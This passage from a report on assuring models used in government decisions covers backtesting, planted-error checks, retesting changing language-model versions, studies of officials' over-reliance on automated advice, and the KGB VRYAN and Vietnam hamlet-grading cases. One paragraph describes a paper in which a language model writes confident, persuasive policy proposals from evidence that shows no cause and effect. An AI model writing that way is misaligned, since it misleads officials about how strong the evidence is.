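England distributes school funding every year, so officials can learn from last year's mistakes. The grain ministry will choose only once between a reserve, contracts and subsidies, and will never see how the rejected options would have turned out, but it can still test parts of its model.

A ministry can check a forecasting model by testing it on a past episode. In August 2010, for example, Russia banned grain exports after a severe drought. The ministry could give its model only the figures available in July 2010, have it forecast import prices for the following months, and compare the forecast with the actual prices. The ministry should also compare the model's forecast with the simplest possible one, that prices stay the same, because a model that does no better than this has added nothing.

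However, the builders know what happened in 2010 and may have adjusted the model until it fitted those events. A model with four adjustable numbers can usually match four past crises even if its theory is nonsense. The builders should therefore set one crisis aside and test the model on it only when they have finished building. This doesn't work well for a language model, because its training data probably includes accounts of all the crises. An accurate price forecast also doesn't show that a reserve would have served the country better than contracts.

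Extreme inputs make useful tests because people often know what the answer should be. If an export ban is impossible, the contracts should come first, with an expected value of 6 billion dollars against 2 billion for the reserve. If a ban is certain, the reserve should come first, by 9 billion to 1 billion. Any other result means something is wrong. A similar test might have exposed the mistake about prices in the railway model. If an analyst had doubled the assumed inflation rate and raised the bidders' figures to match, a loan in the money of the day should have grown, but the model's result would hardly have changed because it was in 2010 prices. Such tests can reveal absurd results at extreme inputs, but the ministry can't use them to find out whether the chance of a ban is 20% or 35%, which is what its decision depends on.

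A second model, built by other people, can reveal mistakes that the first team overlooked, but it may miss mistakes in anything the two models share. If two analysts program the same formula separately, they will probably notice each other's typing errors, but they will both accept a forecast with no pupils in Cumbria. Wyman also suggests checking the most important models by working backwards from the results to the inputs. In the school case, officials could have divided each council's estimated cost by its funding per pupil and compared the answer with a separate count of pupils. Without the separate count, they would only have recovered the same wrong number.

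For the grain decision, a second team should therefore use a different theory of prices as well as different data. If the teams disagree, the ministry knows that at least one model is wrong, though not which one.

Planted errors test the people who do the checking. Britain's energy department trains staff with a deliberately sabotaged model. The grain ministry could go further and measure how many errors its assurer misses. Suppose somebody hides ten errors in a copy of the model, and the assurer finds seven of them along with 14 real ones. If she finds real errors as often as planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is

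14 × 10 ÷ 7 = 20

so about six remain. The estimate is rough. With only ten planted errors, her true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, which puts the real number between 15 and 40. It also depends on planting realistic errors. An assurer who finds every wrong digit may still fail to notice that a model is answering the wrong question, so the planted errors should include a figure in the wrong year's prices, a missing region and an expert judgement that has expired.

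Finally, the ministry can record the model's predictions in advance. The main decision happens only once, but the model also makes predictions that can soon be checked, such as next month's wheat price or whether a supplier will deliver on time. Officials write down each prediction with its probability and leave the list with someone outside the team, so that nobody can change it afterwards. Suppose the model gives each of 20 events a 90% chance, and only 14 of them happen. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, 14 or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time.

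Events often aren't independent, since one storm can delay five ships. Good predictions about ordinary months also don't show how the model would do in a crisis. The main practical difficulty is that the ministry would have to run the model for perhaps a year before relying on it. That delay may be acceptable for a national grain policy, but a minister facing a currency crisis can't wait that long.

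### Black-box and multi-use models

For black-box models, the AQuA Book relies more on careful design and on experts who judge the outputs. Before choosing such a model, the commissioner and the analyst should discuss whether it suits the problem and whether the organisation has the skills to manage it. Analysts usually divide their data into three parts, one to build the model, one to check it and one for a final test. They should also consider automatic alarms for unexpected behaviour and decide in advance when to retrain the model. After delivery, the approver may require regular reports on the model's "health", which would show any loss of accuracy.

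This advice suits predictions about thousands of jobseekers better than national policy decisions, because a ministry can't divide four past cases into three useful parts. The advice to assess the data behind a ready-made model is also hard to follow if the supplier keeps that data secret.

Multi-use models serve several groups for related purposes, and the Government Analysis Function warns that people are especially likely to use them for something their builders never intended. It suggests a steering group with senior members from each user group. Different analysts and assurers may look after different parts of a large model, so after every change someone must check that the parts still work together. The analysts should also explain the model's limits clearly to all users.

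A general-purpose language model is an extreme case of a multi-use model. Its developer didn't build it for grain policy, and the ministry has no influence over its design. The ministry should therefore treat each new task as the reuse of an old model, and validate the model again for that task. A test showing that the model can summarise farmers' letters is not a reason to trust it to compare supply contracts.

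### Language models that change with each version

The second edition of the AQuA Book came ten years after the first. In *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (Government Actuary's Department, 2025), a member of the drafting team notes that language models improved significantly while the team was working on it. Suppliers may replace a model several times a year, so a ministry that spends three months checking one version may finish just as the next is released.

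A group of software testers from across the British government has written a framework that deals with this problem more directly. They published a trial version in June 2025, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from the government's Central Digital and Data Office. The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, separates tests of the whole system, including its data and screens, from evaluation of the AI model inside it. It also recommends different tests for different kinds of system. For a rule base, testers check that every rule is correct and that none is missing. For a language model, they check facts, look for harmful content and try different ways of asking questions.

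The framework's most relevant advice is to test again whenever the model, its data or the software around it changes, and to keep a record of versions. Without this record, officials can't reproduce a fault or tell when it first appeared. For a language model, the record should also include the instructions, the settings and any documents the system retrieved. The ministry should also save the answers, because nobody can run a version again if the supplier withdraws it.

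Suppose the grain ministry has 200 test questions about its purchasing rules, with correct answers from its lawyers. The old and new versions of a model both get 180 right, but the new version may have corrected 12 old mistakes and made 12 new ones, perhaps all about contracts with foreign suppliers. The assurer should therefore read the 24 answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is much less work than reading all 200.

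Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, two runs of the same version will give one right answer and one wrong answer 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Officials therefore need to ask each question several times. They should also keep some questions secret, because a later version may have learned the answers to any that the ministry publishes.

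Most of the AQuA Book's procedure works for language models. An official can be responsible for a new version, a separate assurer can check it, and the logs can record what changed. Verification is more limited. Officials can check the retrieval program and the instructions against a specification, but they have no specification for the model's billions of parameters. Validation is even harder when the task is to recommend a policy. The framework gives examples of measurable results, such as a model that gets 92% of its test cases right when the target was 90%. Measuring such results requires known correct answers, which the grain ministry doesn't have for its main decision.

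One of the framework's principles is that people can't trust or fix an AI decision that they can't explain or interpret. Taken literally, this would rule out most policy recommendations from language models. The framework relaxes this requirement for cases such as medicine, where it may be enough to interpret what a model might be doing. That exception seems more reasonable in medicine than in national policy, because doctors can often compare a model's predictions with what later happened to thousands of patients.

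A ministry can avoid part of the problem by using the language model for tasks whose answers officials can check, such as finding clauses in contracts, and by ranking the options with a separate calculation. A new version of the model can then change the ranking only by changing a figure that somebody can look up. The ministry should also agree with the supplier on how long the old version will remain available, so it can return to that version if the new one fails the tests.

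## How officials respond to automated advice in experiments

Even a system that has passed every check will sometimes give bad advice, and the outcome then depends on whether an official notices. Researchers study this by giving people decisions to make, along with advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Immigration cases with and without algorithms

In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), Janssen, Hartog and colleagues based their test on the work of the Dutch immigration service. Participants read the relevant law and granted or refused 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit, each with an undisputed right answer. They worked without help, with suggestions from business rules, or with suggestions from a machine-learning model. They could look up the rules and data behind each business-rule suggestion, but for machine-learning suggestions they saw only an estimate of how certain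 each one was. In both cases, half of the suggestions were wrong.

The average numbers of correct decisions out of 30 were:

| Participants | No algorithm | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Janssen and colleagues conclude that algorithms help people decide correctly, and that transparent ones help more. The averages fit this, but a yes-or-no suggestion that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the suggestions alone can't explain the improvement. It probably came from the information shown with them. Participants could compare a listed rule with the case and notice that it didn't apply, and the certainty estimates may also have warned them.

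Experience made a bigger difference than the type of algorithm. Experienced participants did better without help than inexperienced ones did with business rules. But "experienced" meant only having applied for a Dutch visa or permit. Janssen and colleagues couldn't recruit enough officials from the immigration service, so they tested mostly master's students and a few civil servants. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who have handled such cases for years. Participants also had to grant or refuse every application, whereas an official with doubts could ask for more information.

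### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Participants who received suggestions from a machine-learning system made an average of 5.35 mistakes in 30 cases. The published totals don't show how many of these mistakes came from following wrong suggestions and how many came from rejecting right ones.

Suppose two officials in the grain ministry each predict whether 100 foreign suppliers will deliver on time. The system's advice is right about 80 suppliers and wrong about 20, and the ministry later learns which ones delivered on time.

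| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 18 | 4 |
| Right advice rejected (out of 80) | 3 | 17 |
| Correct predictions (out of 100) | 79 | 79 |

The officials have the same score but opposite problems. A accepts almost everything, including 90% of the wrong advice. B catches most of the wrong advice but also throws out a fifth of the right advice. If the ministry warned both of them to be more sceptical, B might do even worse. (Neither official does better than someone who simply follows all the advice and gets 80 right.)

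The table still doesn't show what the advice changed. If A had already made the same wrong prediction about ten of those 18 suppliers before she saw the advice, the advice misled her only eight times. Some researchers therefore ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. They then count helpful switches, from a wrong answer to right advice, and harmful switches, from a right answer to wrong advice.

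### Automation bias and selective adherence

People might follow a computer's bad advice because they would follow any adviser's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* by comparing responses to identical advice from an algorithm and from human experts.

Participants acted as board members of a Dutch secondary school and chose which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher they saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe.

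| Study | Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score: algorithm | Consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they defined as trusting an algorithm more than a human adviser. The small differences in their first two studies could easily be due to chance. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed human consultants.

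The experiment measures how much the scores influenced participants. It cannot measure error, because the teachers were invented and nobody knows which of them should have lost their jobs. If the scores were 95% accurate, the large majority who overruled them may have been rejecting good advice. Each participant also saw an unfamiliar system only once, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials might defer more to a system that has served them well for years.

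The second study also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it agrees with one's existing beliefs. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had this name, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch name. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted the direction, so they halved this figure, putting it below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

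Most of the gap in dismissals between Moroccan-Dutch and Dutch teachers came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They dismissed 12.9% of the Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 6.2% of the Dutch ones. Participants who thought an algorithm had produced it dismissed 11.6% and 10.6%, respectively. The sample was too small to show that the two sources differ, but these results are weak evidence for selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

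Among civil servants, the pattern reversed. They dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in 5.0% of cases and the Dutch one in 8.3%. The survey took place in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because their invitation came from a panel with links to the government.

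Real decisions offer some support for selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study of Kentucky court records, in which judges more often accepted low risk scores for white defendants and overruled similar scores for black defendants. But the judges may have had other information about these defendants, so the records can't prove that race was the reason.

Automation bias and selective adherence seem to need different remedies, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc don't propose any. An official who accepts advice without enough checking needs time, a reason and a way to check it. A minister who prefers the grain reserve may already check carefully whenever the system recommends the import contracts. Telling her that the system makes mistakes would give her another reason to ignore advice she dislikes. She needs to apply the same checks to advice she likes, or to judge the evidence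 before she knows which option it favours.

*Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) applies similar ideas to city planning. A policymaker choosing between a park, a commercial centre and flats may pick the option that fits her existing views, or the one listed first. Van Rooy suggests that the system offer varied options and explain how each serves the city's goals. He doesn't test this, and a policymaker who already wants the park might just use the explanation to justify it.

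### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

People have died in air defence accidents both when operators relied on faulty automated systems and when they rejected correct information from them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Patriot missile systems had failed to identify or track aircraft correctly, and the operators' usual practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

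Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some read a description of a highly competent adviser, and others read about a less competent one.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to use the AI system's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

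This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officials more vulnerable to bad advice, because it might give them confidence without teaching them where such systems fail. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, rather than training them, and these people may have differed in other ways too. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that fairly junior soldiers identify aircraft. That is reasonable for their task, but it makes the results less relevant to ministers.

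Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely. The researchers suspect that training helped but say they can't prove it. Another weakness is that the public's answers came from the earlier survey, whose results had appeared by June 2023, so the cadets had had about two more years to get used to chatbots. The cadets also all came from an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries.

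Better systems may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officials who use a system that is rarely wrong get little practice at noticing its errors.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Studies use different tasks, so he converted their results to a common scale:

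effect = (average score in one group − average score in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

In studies with 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any support. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with support did better than about 70% of those without it. The effect varied widely between studies.

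This comparison can't show whether the explanations helped, because the supported group also received the advice. Haag therefore also compared advice with and without an explanation, in studies with 7,706 participants. The effect was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of those who saw only the advice.

Even this small benefit may be exaggerated. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from unclear rules for assigning people to groups. In studies with a low risk, the effect was 0.05, which could be due to chance. Haag also found no statistically significant differences between types of explanation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02.

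Haag included only tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a review is genuine. Most of the studies used explanations added to a black-box model afterwards, so they provide little evidence about readable models. Haag also measured only overall accuracy, which may hardly change if explanations prevent some mistakes and cause others.

This may have happened in an experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. In March 2025, 200 people recruited online judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI model's advice, then gave a final answer. For 102 of them, the advice came with a feature attribution. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of its advice was wrong.

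On average, each participant made 0.6 helpful switches and one harmful switch, so the advice slightly reduced the number of correct answers. Afterwards, participants rated how well they understood the system, how competent it seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who felt they understood it better also rated it as more competent and more responsible, and higher ratings of competence and responsibility were each associated with more harmful switches. Overall, people who felt they understood the system made more harmful switches, but when Matschak and colleagues held the competence and responsibility ratings constant, a feeling of understanding was associated with fewer.

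Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase trust without helping people recognise when the advice deserves it. The mechanism is plausible, but their direct evidence is weaker than this suggests. They randomly assigned the explanations but not the feeling of understanding. Their published correlations imply that people who received explanations made only about 0.3 more harmful switches in the 12 tasks, and chance would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the tasks, so people who had followed the system more often may have justified their choices by rating it as more competent.

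Neither Haag's averages nor this experiment is a reason for a ministry to remove explanations, because a minister still has to defend her choice even if the explanation doesn't improve it. But a supplier can't claim that its system is safe just because it explains its advice.

### Advice from language models

Experiments usually give people a single suggestion to accept or reject. A language model may instead write several pages containing many claims, and an official may copy some, rewrite others and forget the rest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that long answers, back-and-forth conversation and the wide range of tasks make over-reliance harder to measure.

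Fluent writing may also make weak advice more convincing. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes how a model could write a persuasive policy proposal from evidence that doesn't show cause and effect. For example, it might recommend farm subsidies because countries that pay them have fewer shortages, although those countries may have fewer shortages because they are richer. The model also writes about farming in the same confident tone as about tax, so readers can't tell from the tone when the evidence is weak. The paper argues this point but doesn't test how officials behave.

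*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment on people who consult both their employer's AI system and one of their own. In each round, 69 participants made a numerical forecast for a municipal task, received advice and made a final forecast. When they had advice from both systems, they gave their first forecast roughly a third of the weight in their final one. Suppose an official first expects 900 applications, the office system predicts 1,200 and her own chatbot predicts 1,500. If she gave each a third of the weight, her final forecast would be 1,200.

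The researchers also tested a way for the employer to counteract a private chatbot's errors. If the chatbot's forecasts are usually 300 too high, the office system can show a figure that is 300 too low. This reduced the average error but didn't remove it. This method would be a bad idea for a government, because officials would see a figure that the system's owners know to be wrong, and no explanation of it could be both faithful and persuasive. A ministry would do better to tell officials that the chatbot's forecasts are usually too high.

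### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for signs of disease in X-rays. Those who answered first agreed with the AI system less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the system less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The task took no longer with the extra step.

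General scepticism can do more harm than good, so the remedy has to help officials tell right advice from wrong. Suppose Official A, who follows 77 pieces of right advice and 18 pieces of wrong advice, starts to reject a random tenth of the advice she used to follow. She avoids about two mistakes but makes about eight new ones. That is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than four times as much damage as rejecting right advice.

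Answering before seeing automated advice doesn't fully protect people from being misled by it. In Matschak and colleagues' experiment, every participant answered first, and some still changed their answers for the worse after seeing the advice. Because no one saw the advice first, the experiment can't show how many mistakes answering first prevented.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compares several ways to reduce over-reliance on an AI system's advice. In the experiment, 199 people changed the ingredients of meals to make them healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. The measures also helped people who enjoy thinking hard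 more than people who don't, so the officials who most need them may benefit least.

Another remedy is to display uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less and answered more questions correctly. More impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The phrases also made people less confident in the system. Their improved accuracy suggests that they had been trusting it too much, though a supplier may still see the lower confidence as a drawback.

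*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites further studies in which displaying uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice and think more carefully. It also distinguishes explaining an answer from explaining why the model is uncertain about it. In the grain ministry, a minister would know what to investigate after reading "Two of the four experts doubt that suppliers would deliver during a ban", but not after reading "70% confident".

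Displaying a system's confidence can help only if that confidence is lower when the system is more likely to be wrong. The British transport ministry's consultation tool reported almost 100% confidence even for wrong answers, so displaying its confidence would have made over-reliance worse.

The time required depends on the number of decisions. A 30-second delay for each of the grain ministry's 4,000 document summaries would add up to 33 hours. For one choice between a reserve, contracts and subsidies, even an hour for each minister to write down a preferred option and the reasons would add little time. However, a minister who has written down a preference may defend it, which could make selective adherence worse. It may be safer to ask ministers first for their goals and the evidence that would change their minds.

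### When nobody knows the right answer

Most of these tasks have a known answer, such as whether a car costs more than 15,000 dollars or whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. National policy questions seldom do, so the results apply to them only in part.

The findings apply best to the parts of a policy decision that officials can check, such as the size of the harvest or the text of a contract. The percentages are less useful because participants usually decided alone, within minutes and without serious consequences. A cabinet may take months to decide, and other ministries may look for faults in the advice. But the cabinet may also make the final choice in a hurry, and ministers may hesitate to question a recommendation that several departments have already approved.

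The grain ministry could test its own officials by hiding a fault in its one-page recommendation, such as a security score that doesn't match the interviews. One group would receive the page with the switching values and another would receive it without them. If the switching values raised the share of officials who found the fault from 30% to 60%, a test with 50 people in each group would detect the difference almost nine times in ten. The test would show whether the switching values help officials notice a fault, but not whether the ministry then chooses a better policy.

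Researchers can test for selective adherence without knowing which policy option is better. They could ask officials which of two options they prefer, then randomly give each official a page recommending one of the two, with equally strong evidence either way. If officials ask for more checks when the page recommends the option they dislike, they are treating the advice selectively.

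## Two cases of strategic planning guided by a computed score

Historical cases prove less than experiments, but they are worth studying because no experiment can reproduce a government that relies on a computed score for years. From 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model to judge whether the United States was becoming strong enough to attack. Ten years earlier, American forces in Vietnam had begun to grade the security of villages by computer, and they used the grades to help choose where to bomb.

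### The KGB's measure of Soviet strength

Most of what outsiders know about the KGB's model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government partly declassified the report in 2015. The board, a group of independent advisers to the president, wanted to know whether Soviet leaders had really feared an American attack in the early 1980s.

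In the late 1970s the KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the small group that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. The Politburo approved a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

Military and economic specialists gave the model about 40,000 elements, each with a weight. Some 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program combined military, economic and political power into one number, with the United States fixed at 100:

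| Soviet rating | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | Safe, with a comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The reading by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold; anything lower meant dangerous inferiority |

The Politburo reportedly received a report based on the model every month. If the rating fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to warn the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The American report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks, but censors blacked out the words introducing it, so readers can't tell who made the claim.

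### What an inspection could have found

Checking 40,000 weights at one minute each would take about 17 working weeks. But the worst faults were in the design, and a sceptical official could have found them without opening the program.

One fault was the choice of factors, reportedly those that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. The Soviet Union fought in that war for almost four years, long enough to turn labour and raw materials into tanks, but a nuclear war might end before factories could replace any lost weapons. Nuclear deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. The board estimated that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered about 1,500 warheads, only about a quarter of the 6,100 their war plans required. Even so, it is hard to imagine an American president accepting the losses that 1,500 warheads would cause.

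KGB analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model measured superiority, so no reading could confirm or refute this assumption. History provided some evidence against it, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and had far more of them than the Soviet Union for years afterwards. Even Marshal Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet general staff, wrote in September 1983 that a country under attack would always keep enough weapons to retaliate, and that only "suicides" would count on striking first. (He still accused the Americans of preparing to do so.)

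Combining everything into one number hid important differences. Suppose, to simplify, that the rating were the plain average of a military, an economic and a political score. A country with scores of 75, 35 and 25 would get 45, and so would one with 30, 55 and 50, although the first has strong forces and a poor economy and the second has weak forces and a better economy. If the first country's economic score then fell by 16 points, its rating would drop below 40 even though its military strength hadn't changed. The rating could also fall simply because the American economy grew, since the scale fixed American power at 100. An inspector might also have questioned the threshold of 40. With a threshold of 50, the Soviet Union would already have been in danger by 1984, and with one of 30 it would have been well above the danger level.

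In 1981 the KGB also began an operation under the same name, sending officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, describes a February 1983 directive that ordered them to find out how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Officers in the United States had to watch the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. The list also included missile depots, which would have been much more informative.

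A sign is evidence of an attack only if it is more common before an attack than at other times. Hospitals also stock up on blood in peacetime, so a full blood bank is weak evidence. The board found that officers had to report every two weeks even when they had nothing new to report. None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their own office might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy the demand for them. The number of reports therefore partly reflected Moscow's own anxiety.

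### The dispute over the war scare

The board concluded that the fear was real, but it could not establish how much the computer model influenced the Politburo. It found no link between the model and military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's ratings. The board also guessed, plausibly, that the leaders trusted such a number because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

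The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Several writers have claimed that the world came close to nuclear war and that VRYAN caused the Soviet alarm.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects this account, drawing largely on East German and Czechoslovak archives. He argues that the project, which he calls RYaN, was still research at the time. About a month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about the project had not yet been made. The intelligence services settled their final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, considered the project a "burdensome waste of time". A senior official of the Soviet Communist Party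 pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for nuclear attacks, and saw no reason to trust a Soviet system more.

Miles also traces most of the evidence for a near-war to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Four books that seem to confirm each other are essentially versions of his recollections. An official who finds the same claim in four briefings should check whether the briefings share a source.

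Miles and the board may be describing partly different systems. The model the board describes had 40,000 elements and rated national power from 1979, whereas Miles mainly describes a system for processing signs of an imminent attack. If the two were separate, his evidence doesn't refute the reading of 45. His evidence does make it less likely that Soviet leaders would have started a war because of a computer's output, since so many intelligence professionals distrusted the project.

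The documents published by the National Security Archive support the view that the fear was genuine. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Eight days after Able Archer ended, the Soviet defence minister wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for war. A general who had served in the missile forces recalled that they went on combat alert, and that they knew it was an exercise but couldn't completely rule out an attack. The Archive concedes there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

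Miles and the Archive read the same conversation differently. In July 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, because nobody builds factories and palaces to destroy them. Miles quotes this to show that Andropov understood American restraint. The Archive calls the passage ominous and includes Andropov's next words, "Maybe I am wrong", which Miles leaves out. Both readings seem defensible, since Andropov may have thought an attack unlikely but been unable to dismiss it.

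Evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid doesn't show that the model caused their fear, because they had other reasons for it. In the spring of 1983, 40 American ships practised all-out war against Soviet forces in the Pacific, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. The leaders also remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941. They might have been just as worried without the model, and their worry may have been the reason for building it.

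The board directed its main criticism at American analysts, who had made a similar mistake without any model. In 1984 they reported that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board wanted such reports to set out each major interpretation, its probability and the harm that would follow if the president wrongly rejected it. Taking the Soviet fear seriously would have done little harm if it was propaganda, but ignoring it could have led to nuclear war if it was real. An interpretation with a probability of only 20% might therefore have deserved most of the president's attention.

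### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

The evidence on the American case is much better, because the computer tapes survived. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam started the Hamlet Evaluation System to track their war against the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south. American advisers graded each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match actual conditions, so the United States hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective measure.

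Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, explain how the new version worked. From July 1969 American advisers and South Vietnamese officials visited hamlets, interviewed people and answered 169 questions on security, politics and the economy. Most of the questions fell into 19 groups. For each group the computer began by treating the five grades as equally likely, and then updated their probabilities after every answer with Bayes's rule:

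P(grade | answer) = P(grade) × P(answer | grade) ÷ P(answer)

P(answer | grade) is the probability of getting that answer in a hamlet that truly has that grade. The designers supplied these probabilities in tables.

For example, suppose a question asks whether the Viet Cong collected taxes last month, the answer is no, and the chance of a "no" is 90% in an A hamlet, 70% in a B, 50% in a C, 30% in a D and 10% in an E. The probabilities of the five grades become 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. The computer gave an A five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E, so the average here is 3.8, which it would round to 4, a B.

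Three more questions with the same chances and the same answer would raise the average to about 4.6, which rounds to an A. The calculation is correct only if the four answers are independent evidence. If they all came from one village chief who was afraid to mention the Viet Cong, the computer treated one person's report as four pieces of evidence.

The computer then combined the rounded scores of the 19 groups, two or three at a time. To combine two, it took their average and rounded down. A hamlet with scores of 4.49 and 3.49 averages almost 4, and one with 3.51 and 2.51 averages about 3. But both pairs round to 4 and 3, so both hamlets get a C. The designers also changed how the system combined groups between 1970 and 1971 to give economic questions less influence, so a hamlet's grade could change even if nothing there had changed.

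Air Force planners used the overall grade as one factor in choosing targets for each week's planned bombing. They also considered enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and the military's aims in the region. In a summary of their study, Dell and Querubin note that the computer neither saved nor printed the unrounded scores, because of its limited capacity. Planners therefore couldn't tell whether a hamlet had narrowly missed a better grade or a worse one.

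The redesign answered critics who had complained in 1968 that the grades were unreliable, but it did not address whether a low grade was a good reason to bomb a hamlet. The American army and marines disagreed about that at the time. The army relied on overwhelming firepower, while the marines placed small units in villages and built schools and roads, partly because heavy firepower was likely to hurt the people they were protecting.

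### What the bombing did

Comparing bombed hamlets with others can't show the effect of the bombing, because the Air Force may have bombed places where the insurgency was already growing. Dell and Querubin used the rounding of the scores to solve this problem. They found the designers' probability tables in uncatalogued documents at an army base and applied them to the answers on the old tapes to recalculate the missing scores.

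Two hamlets just above and just below a threshold are almost equally secure, but they get different grades, and the Air Force was more likely to bomb the one with the lower grade. Near the threshold, the grade therefore works almost like a lottery. In simplified form, the calculation is

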